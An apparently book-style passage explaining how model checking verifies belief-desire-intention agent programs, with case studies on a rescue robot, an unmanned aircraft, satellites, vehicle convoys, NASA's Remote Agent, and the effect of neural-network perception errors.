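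The language has no operator for "at the next moment", partly because it is often unclear what should count as the next step of a BDI program. It also has no clock times or probabilities. It cannot express "for every square" directly, so an engineer has to write a separate clause for each square. Engineers have still found the language useful beyond small examples. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017), for instance, uses it to specify properties of a vehicle's agent.

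### The rescue robot on nine squares

The robot that searches for an earthquake survivor shows how these parts fit together. Its agent starts with the goal "leave", which it achieves when it comes to believe that it can leave the area. The program has five plans for this goal:

| What the robot believes | What it does |
|---|---|
| It is not at any square, and some square is unchecked | Records that it is at that square and moves there |
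| It is at a square, it has no belief that a human is there, and another square is unchecked | Marks its square as empty, records that it is at the other square and moves there |
| It is at a square, it has no belief that a human is there, and no other square is unchecked | Marks its square as empty |
| It is at a square and a human is there | Records "found" |
| The area is empty | Records "leave" |

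Suppose the robot never sees anyone. It marks eight squares as empty, one after another. In the ninth, it finds no unchecked square left, so it marks that one as empty too, concludes that the whole area is empty, and records that it can leave.

The robot can learn that a human is present only from a percept. Without an environment model, the tool could therefore check only the executions in which the robot sees nobody. In Dennis and colleagues' model, the robot either sees a human or does not, at random, each time the agent requests percepts. If the robot visited the nine squares in a fixed order, requested percepts once in each and stopped when it saw someone, there would be ten executions: nine that end with a sighting, one for each square, and one with no sighting. The real number is larger because the interpreter requests percepts repeatedly.

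This random model makes almost no assumptions. It even includes executions in which a human appears in a square and vanishes a moment later. A property that holds in every execution of the model also holds for any realistic pattern of sightings. However, AJPF may report a counterexample that could never occur in practice, and an engineer then has to decide whether to change the program or the model.

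As a formula, the requirement for leaving (the robot must believe that it has found the human or that the area is empty) looks like this, where s is the searching robot:

□(B_s can_leave ⇒ (B_s found ∨ B_s area_empty))

The property that the robot visits every square if it never sees a human needs nine clauses on the 3 × 3 grid, from ◇B_s at(0,0) to ◇B_s at(2,2).

Neither property guarantees that the robot finds anybody. For that, Dennis and colleagues add the assumptions that the sensors and the movement are correct and that the human stays still. The proof works by contradiction:

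1. Suppose the robot never believes it sees the human.
2. By the property that AJPF verified, it eventually believes it is at each of the nine squares, including the one where the human is.
3. Its movement is correct, so when it believes it is at that square, it really is there.
4. Its sensors are correct, so it then believes it sees the human, which contradicts the starting point.

The robot must therefore see the human at some moment, and because its sensors are correct, the two are then in the same square. Dennis and colleagues used the Logics Workbench, an automatic prover, for this step.

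The assumption about movement holds only if one ignores the time a move takes. In the printed program, the searching robot records that it is at the next square just before it issues the command to move, so its belief is false during the move. If a wheel jams, the robot may mark a square as empty without having reached it. The lifting robot's program avoids part of this problem by issuing the command first and recording the new position afterwards.

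### State explosion

The rescue robot perceives only one thing. With n yes-or-no percepts, the environment model can return any of 2ⁿ combinations each time the agent requests them, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with every request. Researchers call this growth state explosion.

Dennis measured how assumptions about the environment affect the number of states explored and the time taken, using a cruise control agent that receives four percepts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. The property to be checked was that once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, it will always later come to believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. With all sixteen combinations of percepts allowed, AJPF explored 4,906 states in 32 minutes and 17 seconds. When Dennis assumed that the driver never presses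 both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, AJPF explored 1,677 states in 8 minutes and 22 seconds.

The assumptions saved time, but they also hid a fault. The original program could override a driver who tried to accelerate unsafely. When Dennis removed that override, the program no longer satisfied the property in the unrestricted environment, but it still passed in the restricted one because the drivers there never accelerated unsafely. Dennis then ran it in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time. A runtime monitor, a separate program that compares incoming events with the assumptions behind a proof, detected the violation and gave a warning. A certifier could therefore accept a restricted model if the car carries such a monitor, but someone would still have to decide how the car should respond to a warning. Dennis mentions logging the event,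 handing control to a human and entering a fail-safe mode.

Adding agents multiplies the number of states to check. If a searching robot and a lifting robot each have 1,000 states, the pair can have up to a million. Dennis and colleagues reduce this number by checking each robot alone, with random messages as well as random percepts. They show that the searcher sends a message when it finds someone, and that the lifter frees the human when it receives such a message. If messages always arrive, then once the searcher believes it has found a human, the lifter will eventually believe the human is free. A radio engineer can test the assumption about messages separately.

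Even with such measures, AJPF typically takes minutes or hours, and in extreme cases days. It spends most of that time running the Java code to generate the states. Dennis, Fisher and Webster therefore changed AJPF so that it can generate the graph of states once and export it to other model checkers. They doubt that this speeds up a single check, but engineers can reuse the graph to check many properties.

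Exporting the graph also makes it possible to check other kinds of properties. PRISM, one of the tools it can be exported to, can calculate probabilities. In one example, a robot hands a table leg to a person and has to judge from the person's gaze and hand position whether to let go. An engineer with figures for the reliability of the sensors and the behaviour of people could use PRISM to calculate how likely the robot is to drop the leg.

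### Why not just test the agent?

Testing is faster than model checking, but each test follows only one execution. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, calculated how many executions a BDI program can have. They assume that every goal has j suitable plans and every plan has k subgoals, except the lowest-level plans, which contain only actions.

Let s(d) be the number of successful executions for a goal with d levels of goals, counting itself. The agent chooses one of j plans, and that plan succeeds only if all k subgoals succeed. Each subgoal can succeed in s(d−1) ways, so together they can succeed in s(d−1)ᵏ ways. This gives

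s(d) = j · s(d−1)ᵏ, with s(0) = 1.

For two plans per goal and two subgoals per plan:

- s(1) = 2 × 1² = 2
- s(2) = 2 × 2² = 8
- s(3) = 2 × 8² = 128
- s(4) = 2 × 128² = 32,768

These figures assume that nothing fails. Many BDI systems respond to a failed plan by trying another. In Winikoff and Cranefield's example, an agent that wants to go home walks to the station, learns that the trains are delayed and decides to take the bus. If there is a bus strike and the rain has stopped, it may cycle.

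With such retries included, a goal whose two plans can each succeed in S ways and fail in F ways has 2S executions in which the first plan tried succeeds, 2FS in which the first fails and the second succeeds, and 2F² in which both fail. A bottom plan consists of one action, which either succeeds or fails, so S = F = 1. A goal at depth 1 therefore has 2 + 2 = 4 successful executions and 2 failed ones.

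A plan one level up contains two such goals, with an action before, between and after them. It succeeds in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. It can fail at the first action (1 way), the first goal (2), the second action (4), the second goal (4 × 2 = 8) or the last action (4 × 4 = 16), which makes 31 ways. A goal at depth 2 therefore has 2 × 16 + 2 × 31 × 16 = 1,024 successful executions and 2 × 31² = 1,922 failed ones. One further level gives the numbers in the last row:

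| Depth | Successful, no retries | Successful, with retries | Failed, with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 | about 18 trillion |

The program at depth 3 is still small, with 21 goals and 62 actions. An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths, and most have far fewer.

Because real programs are less regular than this, Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed a 57-goal workflow system that the car maker Daimler had built with BDI agents. It had 294,912 successful executions without retries, and between about a trillion and 300 million trillion with them, depending on how many actions they assumed in each bottom plan. They also ran two small examples on JACK, an industrial BDI platform, and forced it through every possible choice. JACK produced exactly the 6 and 162 executions that their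 model predicted.

Retries make an agent more reliable but harder to test. In a program with three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and a 5% chance that any action fails, retries reduce the probability of failing the main goal at depth 3 from 72% to 0.81%. Failures become rare, but the number of possible failed executions becomes very large, so ordinary tests will seldom reach a particular one. Winikoff and Cranefield conclude that testing a whole BDI system cannot give assurance that it is correct. They consider formal methods a promising supplement, but judged in 2014 that these could handle only quite small agent systems.

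Their conclusion depends on requiring tests to cover every path. They defend this strict standard by arguing that a plan may behave differently after an earlier plan has failed. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) examines a weaker standard, which requires tests to take every branch of the program at least once but not every combination of branches. The program with 62 actions then needs only 141 tests, and retries make little difference to this number. An ordinary program of the same size with a realistic number of exception handlers, the code that deals with errors, needs at most 122. BDI programs were harder to test than ordinary ones at three of the four sizes Winikoff compared.

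Running 141 tests is feasible, but tests that cover every branch can still miss the faults that model checking is good at finding. For the obstacle robot, one test with only an obstacle and another with only a path would run both plans, but neither would reveal that the robot fails to stop when it detects both.

A model checker can merge executions that reach the same state, so the path counts do not measure its work. A rescue robot free to visit nine squares in any order has 362,880 possible orders. But if its beliefs record only which squares are empty, there are only 512 possible sets of empty squares, and the checker needs to explore each situation only once. Merging helps less when the agent remembers more of its history, because executions that leave different memories leave different states.

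### What a certifier still has to trust

When AJPF reports a counterexample, an engineer can replay it and see whether the agent really misbehaves. When AJPF reports that a property holds, nobody can check the result in the same way, so a certifier has to trust several things:

- **The interpreter.** AJPF checks the program as its own interpreter runs it. Some agent languages also have a standard interpreter, which is often faster and more up to date. Dennis and colleagues compare switching between the two to switching between compilers for the language C, since both should follow the same definition. A proof applies to the finished machine only if its interpreter behaves like the one AJPF used. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) also raises the question of how faithfully AJPF's interpreters reproduce the languages they run.
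- **The checker.** If a bug made JPF skip a branch, AJPF could approve a faulty program. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that there is much weaker assurance for AJPF's search algorithm than for SPIN, a model checker with decades of development behind it, although they tested theirs against well-known pitfalls. Exporting the graph to SPIN avoids AJPF's search but adds the export software to the list.
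- **The environment model.** It must include every percept that matters and let percepts change at every moment when they could change in reality. If the programmers forgot a sensor, the random choices will not include its readings.
- **The size of the example.** The proof about the rescue robot covers a grid of nine squares. A larger grid needs a new check or a separate argument that size makes no difference.
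- **The translation of requirements into formulas.** The tool checks the formula it receives, whether or not the formula expresses what the engineers meant.

Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, regards the operating environment as arguably the biggest external challenge in verifying autonomous systems, and calls the difference between an environment model and the real world the "reality gap". Luckcuck also cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulation still reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test. This is good evidence that simple models help find bugs, but it does not show that a program that passes in one has no bugs.

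The rescue robot example shows how easily a translation can go wrong. In the property about leaving, Dennis and colleagues call the robot's belief "can_leave", but the part of the program they print calls it "leave". This may be only a slip in the paper. But if an engineer ran AJPF on the formula and program as printed, the agent would never believe "can_leave". An "if … then" statement always holds when its condition is never true, so AJPF would verify the property whatever the robot did. An engineer can catch this by using AJPF to check whether the robot never believes "can_leave". If that is confirmed, the original property held only because its condition was never true.

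The position of a bracket can matter just as much. The property about visiting every square should begin "if the robot never believes it sees a human", which is (□¬B human) ⇒ …. In the expanded version with nine clauses, the printed brackets give □(¬B human ⇒ …), which requires that whenever the robot does not currently believe it sees a human, it is in or will later visit each of the nine squares. The program fails this requirement as soon as it leaves a square for good. AJPF would return a counterexample that exposes this mistake, whereas the wrong name would produce a false success.

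Some tools reduce the risk of such mistakes. Luckcuck describes one, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). Engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English, and FRET translates them into temporal logic. FRET could prevent the misplaced bracket, but it could not check whether "can leave" in a requirement refers to the belief "leave" in a program.

### Other tools for BDI programs

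According to *Model Checking of vGOAL*, the first significant work on model checking BDI programs translated a restricted version of AgentSpeak into the input language of SPIN. SPIN is fast, but a certifier then has to trust the translation, and researchers who wanted to check another agent language had to write a new one. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues later designed AJPF to avoid this work. To check programs in a new language, researchers only have to build an interpreter from the AJPF library. AJPF can also check a group of agents written in different languages.

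Other researchers chose to support a single language. One group built a checker around the interpreter for GOAL, a BDI language in which programmers state goals as conditions to achieve. Later work automatically translates single-agent GOAL programs for PRISM or Storm, another checker that handles probabilities. These approaches differ mainly in where an error could go unnoticed. A translator may change a program's meaning before the check begins, while AJPF runs the program directly but depends on its interpreter and is slower.

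*Model Checking of vGOAL* notes that the earlier approaches did not specifically discuss how to handle many goals. This is a serious gap for agents that pursue several goals at once, because the interpreter can interleave the steps for different goals. Winikoff and Cranefield's formula for interleaving two sequences of equal length gives 184,756 possible orderings when each sequence has ten steps, even if every step succeeds.

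AJPF remains in use. The Autonomy and Verification Network, the research group that maintains it, distributes it with interpreters for Gwendolen, GOAL, and a variant of Gwendolen for agents that supervise control systems. In 2026 *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* still recommended using it with Gwendolen. The check does not depend on who wrote the plans, so it could also cover plans from a language model if they are in the program before the check begins.

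## Case studies: aircraft, satellites, convoys and a spacecraft

Engineers have applied model checking to agent programs much larger than the rescue robot's, including programs for an unmanned aircraft, a group of satellites and a vehicle convoy. An earlier NASA project checked part of the software that later controlled a spacecraft. These projects show what the method finds in realistic software, and what happens when engineers translate rules written for people into logic. None of the teams built a learned controller for the same job and tried to verify it, so the results show how far engineers can verify software of this kind, but not how much easier it is to verify than a neural network.

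### Rules for pilots as formulas

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues describe an agent that makes a pilot's decisions for a virtual aircraft called VEC123. The agent, called the Executive, is written in Gwendolen and takes the aircraft through eleven flight phases, from waiting at the airport ramp to taxiing in at the destination. It gets its information from seven subsystems: air traffic control, a detect-and-avoid sensor, fuel, navigation, a route planner, an aircraft health monitor, and a service that reports weather and closed airspace. The Executive queries them one at a time, which prevents a flood of messages and reduces the number of states to check.

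The team wrote 23 requirements. Eight come from the UK Rules of the Air, which pilots must follow. The other fifteen cover airmanship, the things a competent pilot does without a written rule. The team based these on interviews with experts.

One Rule of the Air covers two aircraft that approach each other head-on with a danger of collision: "each shall alter its course to the right". Webster and colleagues translated it as

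□(B intruderAircraft ⇒ ◇B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

The formula requires that whenever the agent believes an intruder is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has switched to the "emergency avoid" phase. The formula does not mention turning right, which the route planner is supposed to handle once the agent has switched phase. It also sets no deadline, so an agent that switched ten minutes later would satisfy it.

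In an earlier version, the agent chose the direction itself. Webster, Fisher and colleagues checked that version in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, using the property □(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right)), which is much closer to the rule. The designers later moved the choice of direction to the planner, so the program that AJPF checks no longer contains the main content of the rule.

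Webster and colleagues translated two more collision rules into the same formula as the head-on rule. One requires the commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision, even when air traffic control has cleared the flight. The other forbids flying close enough to another aircraft to create a danger of collision. They argue that switching phase amounts to "all possible measures" because it is the only thing the Executive can do about an intruder. That is reasonable given the design, but a certifier should count the result as one piece of evidence, not three. The rule about flying too close is also meant to keep pilots out of danger, while the formula covers only what happens after the sensor reports it. To fill this gap, they assumed that the planner always chooses routes that avoid other aircraft. They also assumed that the sensors are always accurate and that the flight control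 system carries out its instructions correctly.

Some of the other formulas are weaker or stricter than the requirements behind them:

| Requirement | What the formula requires | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pay attention to air traffic control | The agent never stops asking the radio subsystem for news | The gap between two requests can be any length |
| Check the fuel before starting to cruise | When the agent orders the cruise route, it has a belief about the fuel level | The level may be too low for the flight |
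| Do not leave for certain airfields if the weather there is bad and radio contact is impossible | If this is so while the aircraft waits at the ramp, it stays there for ever | The aircraft may not leave when the weather clears |
| Keep trying to complete the mission | The agent keeps this goal until it believes the mission is complete | The agent may not give up an impossible mission |

Weak formulas are more dangerous than strict ones, because a strict formula at least produces a counterexample. Webster and colleagues deliberately chose a strict mission requirement. They also had to specify that an agent should stop trying to complete a mission once it is complete, an instruction that a program may well need even though a pilot would not.

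The assumption that sensors are accurate matters a great deal. *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a 2011 report by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, used the probabilistic checker PRISM on a simple hand-written model of an aircraft whose sensor detects an approaching object 95% of the time. The probability that the aircraft always responded as the head-on rule requires was only 87%. This is lower than 95% because the property covers a whole run of the model, and a single missed object violates it. With three independent encounters, for instance, the probability of detecting every object would be 0.95³, or about 86%.

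### An agent that breaks a rule for safety

Webster and colleagues also tested whether the checker would detect a mistake in the earlier agent, which had 44 plans. Near an airfield, aircraft must normally turn left, but they must turn right to avoid a head-on collision. The agent gave priority to avoiding the collision. The team removed this priority, so that the aircraft would begin to turn right and then turn left to follow its route. AJPF found the fault when they checked the head-on rule. The team had planted this error, so the result shows that the method can catch such a mistake, but not how often programmers make one.

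They then made the agent more capable. If an approaching aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn to its own left. An agent that obeyed the rule and turned right would move towards the same side. The improved agent turns left instead, as a sensible pilot would, but this violates the original formula.

Webster and colleagues replaced that formula with three, for an intruder that intends to turn right, one that intends to turn left, and one whose intention is unknown. The agent satisfied all three. An aviation authority can now read the exception and decide whether to accept it, which would be much harder if it were hidden in the weights of a neural network. But the engineers changed the requirement to fit the program, and without review from outside the team, they can keep adjusting the formulas until the program passes.

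### The fuel belief that stayed too long

The later aircraft study found a real bug. The Executive asks for its fuel level at three points in a mission: when it plans the taxi to the runway, when it plans the approach to the destination, and when it plans the taxi to the ramp after landing. Each answer becomes a belief, which the agent should delete once it has used it. The program contained only two deletions. The danger arises as follows:

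1. Before leaving, the agent receives a fuel report and adds a belief such as "200 litres".
2. It receives a route to the runway, but the programmer forgot to delete the fuel belief at this point.
3. Later in the flight, the fuel subsystem sends a lower figure. The agent adds it as a new belief and keeps the old one.
4. The agent now has two beliefs about its fuel. If a plan uses the old one, the agent may approve a route for which it has too little fuel.

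Webster and colleagues found the bug with a property requiring that the agent eventually delete every fuel belief:

□(B fuel(level,L,N) ⇒ ◇¬B fuel(level,L,N))

Here L is the fuel level and N is the report number. AJPF reported a violation after 5 minutes and 41 seconds, having explored 28 new states. The team reran the check in a mode that prints the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions at each step. In the state where the property failed, the aircraft was waiting at the ramp of Sumburgh airport, its destination, and still had a belief that it carried 200 litres.

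Because the mission seemed to be over, the team first suspected the plans for approach and landing, but those plans deleted the fuel belief correctly. They then went through the rest of the program and found that the deletion was missing after the first report. They added one step to one plan and ran the check again. AJPF explored 365 new states in 1 hour, 58 minutes and 46 seconds and found no error. The second run took longer because AJPF can stop at the first violation, but has to explore everything before it can report success.

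Simulated flights had not revealed the bug because the aircraft always carried enough fuel, so the agent made the same correct decision whichever belief it used. Nobody had designed a test in which the aircraft was short of fuel at the moment that would expose the bug.

This is good evidence that model checking finds faults that simulation misses, and the readable beliefs clearly helped the team trace the fault. But the way agents store beliefs also made the fault possible. An ordinary program would probably store the fuel level in a single variable, and each new value would overwrite the last. An agent program stores "200 litres in report 1" and "120 litres in report 2" as two separate statements, and the interpreter does not detect that only one can describe the tank now.

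The team also had to think of the right property to verify. None of the Rules of the Air concerns deleting old beliefs. The requirements to check the fuel before taxiing, cruising and landing would not have exposed the bug either, because they require only that the agent have some belief about its fuel, and an agent with two beliefs about it still meets them.

### Adding distances to the model

Another Rule of the Air forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. A model that sends the agent only messages such as "intruder approaching" contains no distances, so Webster and colleagues built a more detailed one based on a manoeuvre in a flight simulator. In that manoeuvre, the unmanned aircraft flies straight while an intruder approaches head-on without changing course. When the intruder comes within 20,000 feet, the sensor reports it and the unmanned aircraft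 turns right. Once the danger has passed, it turns left to return to its route.

The new model contained the speed, heading and position of both aircraft and held their altitudes constant. The team reduced the agent to the plans needed for this manoeuvre and checked □¬B separationUnsafe, which states that the agent never believes the separation is unsafe. The model adds this belief exactly when the distance between the aircraft falls below 500 feet, so the proof shows that they stay at least that far apart within the model. Without this link between belief and distance, an agent that perceived nothing would normally satisfy the formula too.

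With a fixed sensor range, the model has only one execution. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that checking it could be called testing, but reply that AJPF examines every state in the execution and produces a trace if the property fails. They then varied the range at which the sensor detects the intruder, from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre. The aircraft kept its distance in all of the roughly one thousand resulting versions of the encounter.

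The simulator gave the team a way to check the model itself. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the closest distances between the two aircraft were:

| Source | Minimum separation |
|---|---|
| AJPF's environment model, with instant turns | 1,129 feet |
| AJPF's environment model, with a realistic turn rate | 929 feet |
| Flight simulator | 820 feet |

In the original model, the aircraft changed its heading by 10.6 degrees instantly. In the simulator it turned gradually, at 0.83 degrees per second, so it took longer to get out of the way. The team added this turn rate to the model, which reduced the difference between model and simulator from 309 feet to 109, and checked the property again for every sensor range. They suggest that some of the remaining difference arises because the model's aircraft does not have to roll before it turns.

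The correction made the model more believable, but the remaining error is unsafe because the aircraft still stay further apart in the model than in the simulator. The published comparison also covers only the longest sensor range. With a sensor range of 16,700 feet, the aircraft has less room to turn, so a certifier would want the simulator's figure for that range too. The simulator can also differ from a real aircraft.

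A more detailed environment model can make the check less thorough. In the simple model, the sensor can report "intruder" or "no intruder" at any time, and AJPF tries both, so it explores everything the agent might do in response. In the detailed model, the positions of the aircraft determine what the sensor reports. If no intruder in the model ever flies head-on, the sensor never reports one, the plans for avoiding it never run, and the check would miss a serious bug in those plans.

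Webster and colleagues therefore recommend using several models with different amounts of detail. Engineers can also vary more quantities in the detailed model, but the number of encounters to consider grows quickly. Combining 1,000 sensor ranges with 100 speeds and 360 headings for the intruder would give 36 million encounters.

### Satellites with broken thrusters

The satellite software is a harder test because its programmers did not originally write it to be verified. Each satellite must take a position in a formation. It has thrusters on three axes, each with two fuel lines, and if one line bursts, the agent can switch to the other. Dennis and colleagues had already tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent introduced faults, and in a laboratory on physical satellites, which they pushed off course by hand.

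Model checking then revealed situations that these tests had missed. In one, the agent had already abandoned a manoeuvre when it received news of another broken thruster. In another, it had repaired a thruster, which then broke again. The team added plans for both. Such cases are easy to miss in tests because an engineer, unlike AJPF, usually waits to see how the agent handles one fault before introducing the next.

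The team found other bugs when they tried and failed to prove that a satellite would always get back to its path. Fuel escaping from a burst line can push a satellite off course. The agent then has to switch lines, work out a new path and fly along it. If an order to go to a different position arrived during this process, the agent could end up trying to move to two places at once. A reviewer who read the plans for repairing a thruster and obeying an order separately could easily approve both, because the fault appeared only when the agent did both at the same time.

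The cost of checking depended on how much the team allowed to go wrong:

| What AJPF checked | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, thrusters never break | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One satellite, one particular thruster may break | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, any of three thrusters may break | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| The leader of four satellites changing formation | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

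When only one thruster could break, the team proved that the agent would eventually believe the satellite was holding its position, provided that its plans worked, that switching lines repaired the thruster, and that no break forced it to give up. When any of the three thrusters could break, they proved only that the agent would eventually believe either that the satellite was in position or that it had a broken thruster. An agent that noticed a broken thruster and did nothing would satisfy this weaker property. Proving the stronger property for all three thrusters required an automaton too large to build in a reasonable time.

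To simplify the environment model, Dennis and colleagues also assumed that new information arrived only when the agent acted and that its reasoning was instantaneous. The proofs therefore do not cover a thruster that fails while the agent is choosing a plan. For the formation as a whole, the researchers left out thruster failures and messages from malicious or unknown agents.

### Vehicles in a convoy

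On a road, how long an action takes can matter as much as the decision to take it. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) studies convoys in which a person drives the leading vehicle and the others follow automatically. To join in the middle of a convoy, a vehicle asks the leader for permission. The leader tells the vehicle that will follow the joining vehicle to open a gap of about 17 metres, then gives permission. The driver of the joining vehicle changes lane by hand. Automatic speed control then brings the vehicle closer to the one in front, and automatic steering takes over once they are less than 20 metres apart.

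AJPF cannot measure time, and it was too slow to check several vehicles together. Kamali and colleagues therefore divided the work:

- **Decisions.** They used AJPF to check the program of one following vehicle, with every combination of messages and percepts. For example, they proved that the agent never starts a lane change if it never believes the leader has agreed, and never switches on automatic steering if it never believes it is close enough to the vehicle in front. This took around 12 hours.
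- **Timing.** They drew a simplified model of a leader and three followers by hand and checked it with Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks. The model included estimates from engineers, such as 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change. They proved, among other things, that a vehicle that completes the joining procedure takes between 50 and 90 seconds. Each of these checks took less than 3 seconds, because Uppaal explores only a small diagram of each agent's messages and actions.

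Kamali and colleagues prove a theorem that if each agent has the required decision properties whatever the timing of its inputs, and the simplified model has the required timing properties, then the whole system has both. The theorem depends on keeping beliefs and time in separate formulas. The researchers can therefore specify that a vehicle finishes joining within 90 seconds and changes lane only with permission, but not that the agent must come to believe within half a second that the vehicle in front is braking. The theorem also assumes that the agent's reasoning takes no time. For a convoy travelling at motorway speed with gaps of about 5 metres, a certifier would want measurements that support this assumption.

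The hand-drawn model is another weak point, because it might not match the program. To reduce this risk, the team wrote the model's behaviour, without the timing, as formulas and verified that the agent program satisfied them. They hoped a tool would eventually produce the model automatically.

The most serious limitation is that the proofs cover only a convoy with working communication, although the agent's decisions are probably most important for safety when radio messages arrive late. The convoy then needs one procedure for staying safe until communication recovers and another for breaking up if it does not. Kamali and colleagues left both out of the program because AJPF could no longer verify any property with them included.

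A smaller study, *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, does deal with an emergency. Its agent drives a simulated taxi on a grid. If a collision is unavoidable, the agent should hit the obstacle that will do the least damage. AJPF verified that the agent chooses an obstacle in the "low" category if there is one, and otherwise one in the "moderate" category. This ranking gives the agent a permitted option even when every option is bad. However, the ranking is based only on damage to the taxi, so it might favor hitting a pedestrian over hitting a wall.

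### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

VEC123 flew only in a simulator, the satellites were tested only in a laboratory, and the convoy software ran in a driving simulator and on small outdoor rovers. NASA's Remote Agent, by contrast, controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for part of its mission in May 1999. It had a planner that turned goals into a schedule of activities, an executive that carried out the schedule, and a component that diagnosed faults. It also worked from explicit goals and plans, although it was not a BDI program.

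*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes two attempts to verify this software with the model checker SPIN. For the first, early in development, the team had to simplify part of the prototype and translate it by hand from Lisp into SPIN's own language. This took considerable work, but it revealed five concurrency errors, which occur only when processes running at the same time take their steps in certain orders. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them.

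During the flight, the Remote Agent deadlocked, meaning that some of its processes stopped and waited for something that could no longer happen. The cause was a concurrency error in a part of the software that the first attempt had not covered. It had the same form as one of the five errors that SPIN had found before the flight. In outline, it worked like this:

1. A process checks whether a certain event has happened and finds that it has not, so it prepares to wait.
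2. Before it starts waiting, another process announces the event. No process is waiting yet, so the announcement has no effect.
3. The first process starts to wait for an announcement that it has already missed.

The fault occurs only if the announcement comes in the short interval between the check and the wait, so the software can pass many tests and still stop in space. After the flight, a second team quickly found the error using model checking.

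Model checking had found an error in one part of the software, and an error of the same kind in another part later disrupted a real mission. This is unusually strong evidence for the method. It also shows that a proof about one component establishes little about the component next to it. A certifier needs to know exactly which code the engineers checked and how the rest of the machine could affect it.

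The case gives less support to the argument about readable reasons, because the error was in the code that coordinates processes, not in a belief, a goal or a choice between plans. An engineer who looked up the agent's reasons at the moment of the deadlock might have found a sensible plan with its next step still pending. Software that surrounds a neural network can contain the same kind of error, and engineers can use a model checker to look for it there too.

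## When the agent's beliefs come from learned perception

The proofs about the unmanned aircraft assumed that its sensors were always accurate. In many machines a neural network now interprets the camera images, sometimes incorrectly. The proof about the agent remains valid when that happens, but the agent then makes a choice that is right given its false belief and may be wrong for the actual situation.

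### From pixels to beliefs

In the satellite, the abstraction engine could turn a fuel pressure directly into a belief. A camera image has to go through a neural network first. Suppose a car's agent has this plan:

```
+pedestrian_ahead : {B moving} ← brake
```

The abstraction step leads from an image to this plan roughly as follows:

1. The camera produces an image, which is a grid of brightness values.
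2. The network turns the grid into scores, for example 0.62 for a pedestrian on the road ahead.
3. The abstraction engine compares the score with a threshold that an engineer chose, say 0.5. Because 0.62 is higher, it sends the agent the percept "pedestrian ahead".
4. The agent adds the belief, which triggers the plan, and the car brakes.

The agent never receives the score, so it treats a detection scored 0.51 the same as one scored 0.99. If engineers raise the threshold, the car brakes for fewer phantom pedestrians but misses more real ones. They could instead require three detections in a row. At ten images a second and 20 metres per second, the car would then travel another four metres before braking.

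A model checker can prove, without ever running the network, that the agent brakes whenever it is moving and believes there is a pedestrian ahead. The proof therefore stays valid if engineers retrain the network, replace it with a worse one or leave the lens cap on. But a certifier who wants to conclude that the car brakes for pedestrians needs two statements:

- pedestrian ⇒ B pedestrian_ahead
- B pedestrian_ahead ⇒ ◇A brake

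The proof covers only the statement about braking. Evidence for the statement about detection must come from the separate analysis of whether the agent's beliefs are accurate.

If engineers checked only some combinations of percepts to save time, as in the cruise control example, the proof may not cover everything the network can output. For example, if they never checked "road clear" and "pedestrian ahead" together, the proof doesn't cover what the agent does when the network outputs both.

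*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a perception component report, along with each label, its uncertainty, the supporting evidence and the conditions under which it is expected to be reliable. It should also be able to report "unknown". A programmer could then write a plan for "unknown", such as slowing down, and a model checker could test it. This does not help when the network reports a wrong label with high confidence.

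### What a 1% error rate means

If a network gets 1% of its readings wrong, the danger depends on what the agent does with a single false belief and on whether the errors tend to occur together.

Suppose an aircraft enters a runway the first time it believes the runway is clear, and the network takes 100 readings while another aircraft is on the runway. If each reading has a 99% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the probability that all 100 are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The probability of at least one false belief is therefore about 63%.

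The car brakes if it detects the pedestrian in any of 20 images. If the network's errors are independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian every time is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if the errors are fully correlated, the network misses a given pedestrian either in every image or in none, so the car fails to detect one pedestrian in a hundred.

Full correlation has the opposite effect on the runway, where it reduces the probability of a false belief from 63% to 1%. So neither independence nor full correlation is the cautious assumption in both cases. If a certifier assumes nothing about how errors are related, the probability of at least one error in n readings can be as high as n times the error rate, up to 100%, and the probability that every reading is wrong can be as high as the error rate.

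Reality usually lies between the extremes. In each row of this table, the network misses 1% of pedestrians per reading on average:

| How the misses are distributed | Probability of missing one pedestrian 20 times |
|---|---|
| 1% for every pedestrian, independently | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 50% for one pedestrian in 50, never for the others | about 1 in 50 million |
| 90% for one pedestrian in 90, never for the others | about 1 in 740 |
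| Always for one pedestrian in 100, never for the others | 1 in 100 |

When a detector misses a pedestrian in one image, the cause, such as a dark coat against a low sun, is often still present a tenth of a second later, so the detector may miss the pedestrian again. A test on unrelated images measures only the average miss rate. Engineers need recordings of whole encounters to measure how often misses occur in a row.

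### Putting the network's errors into the model

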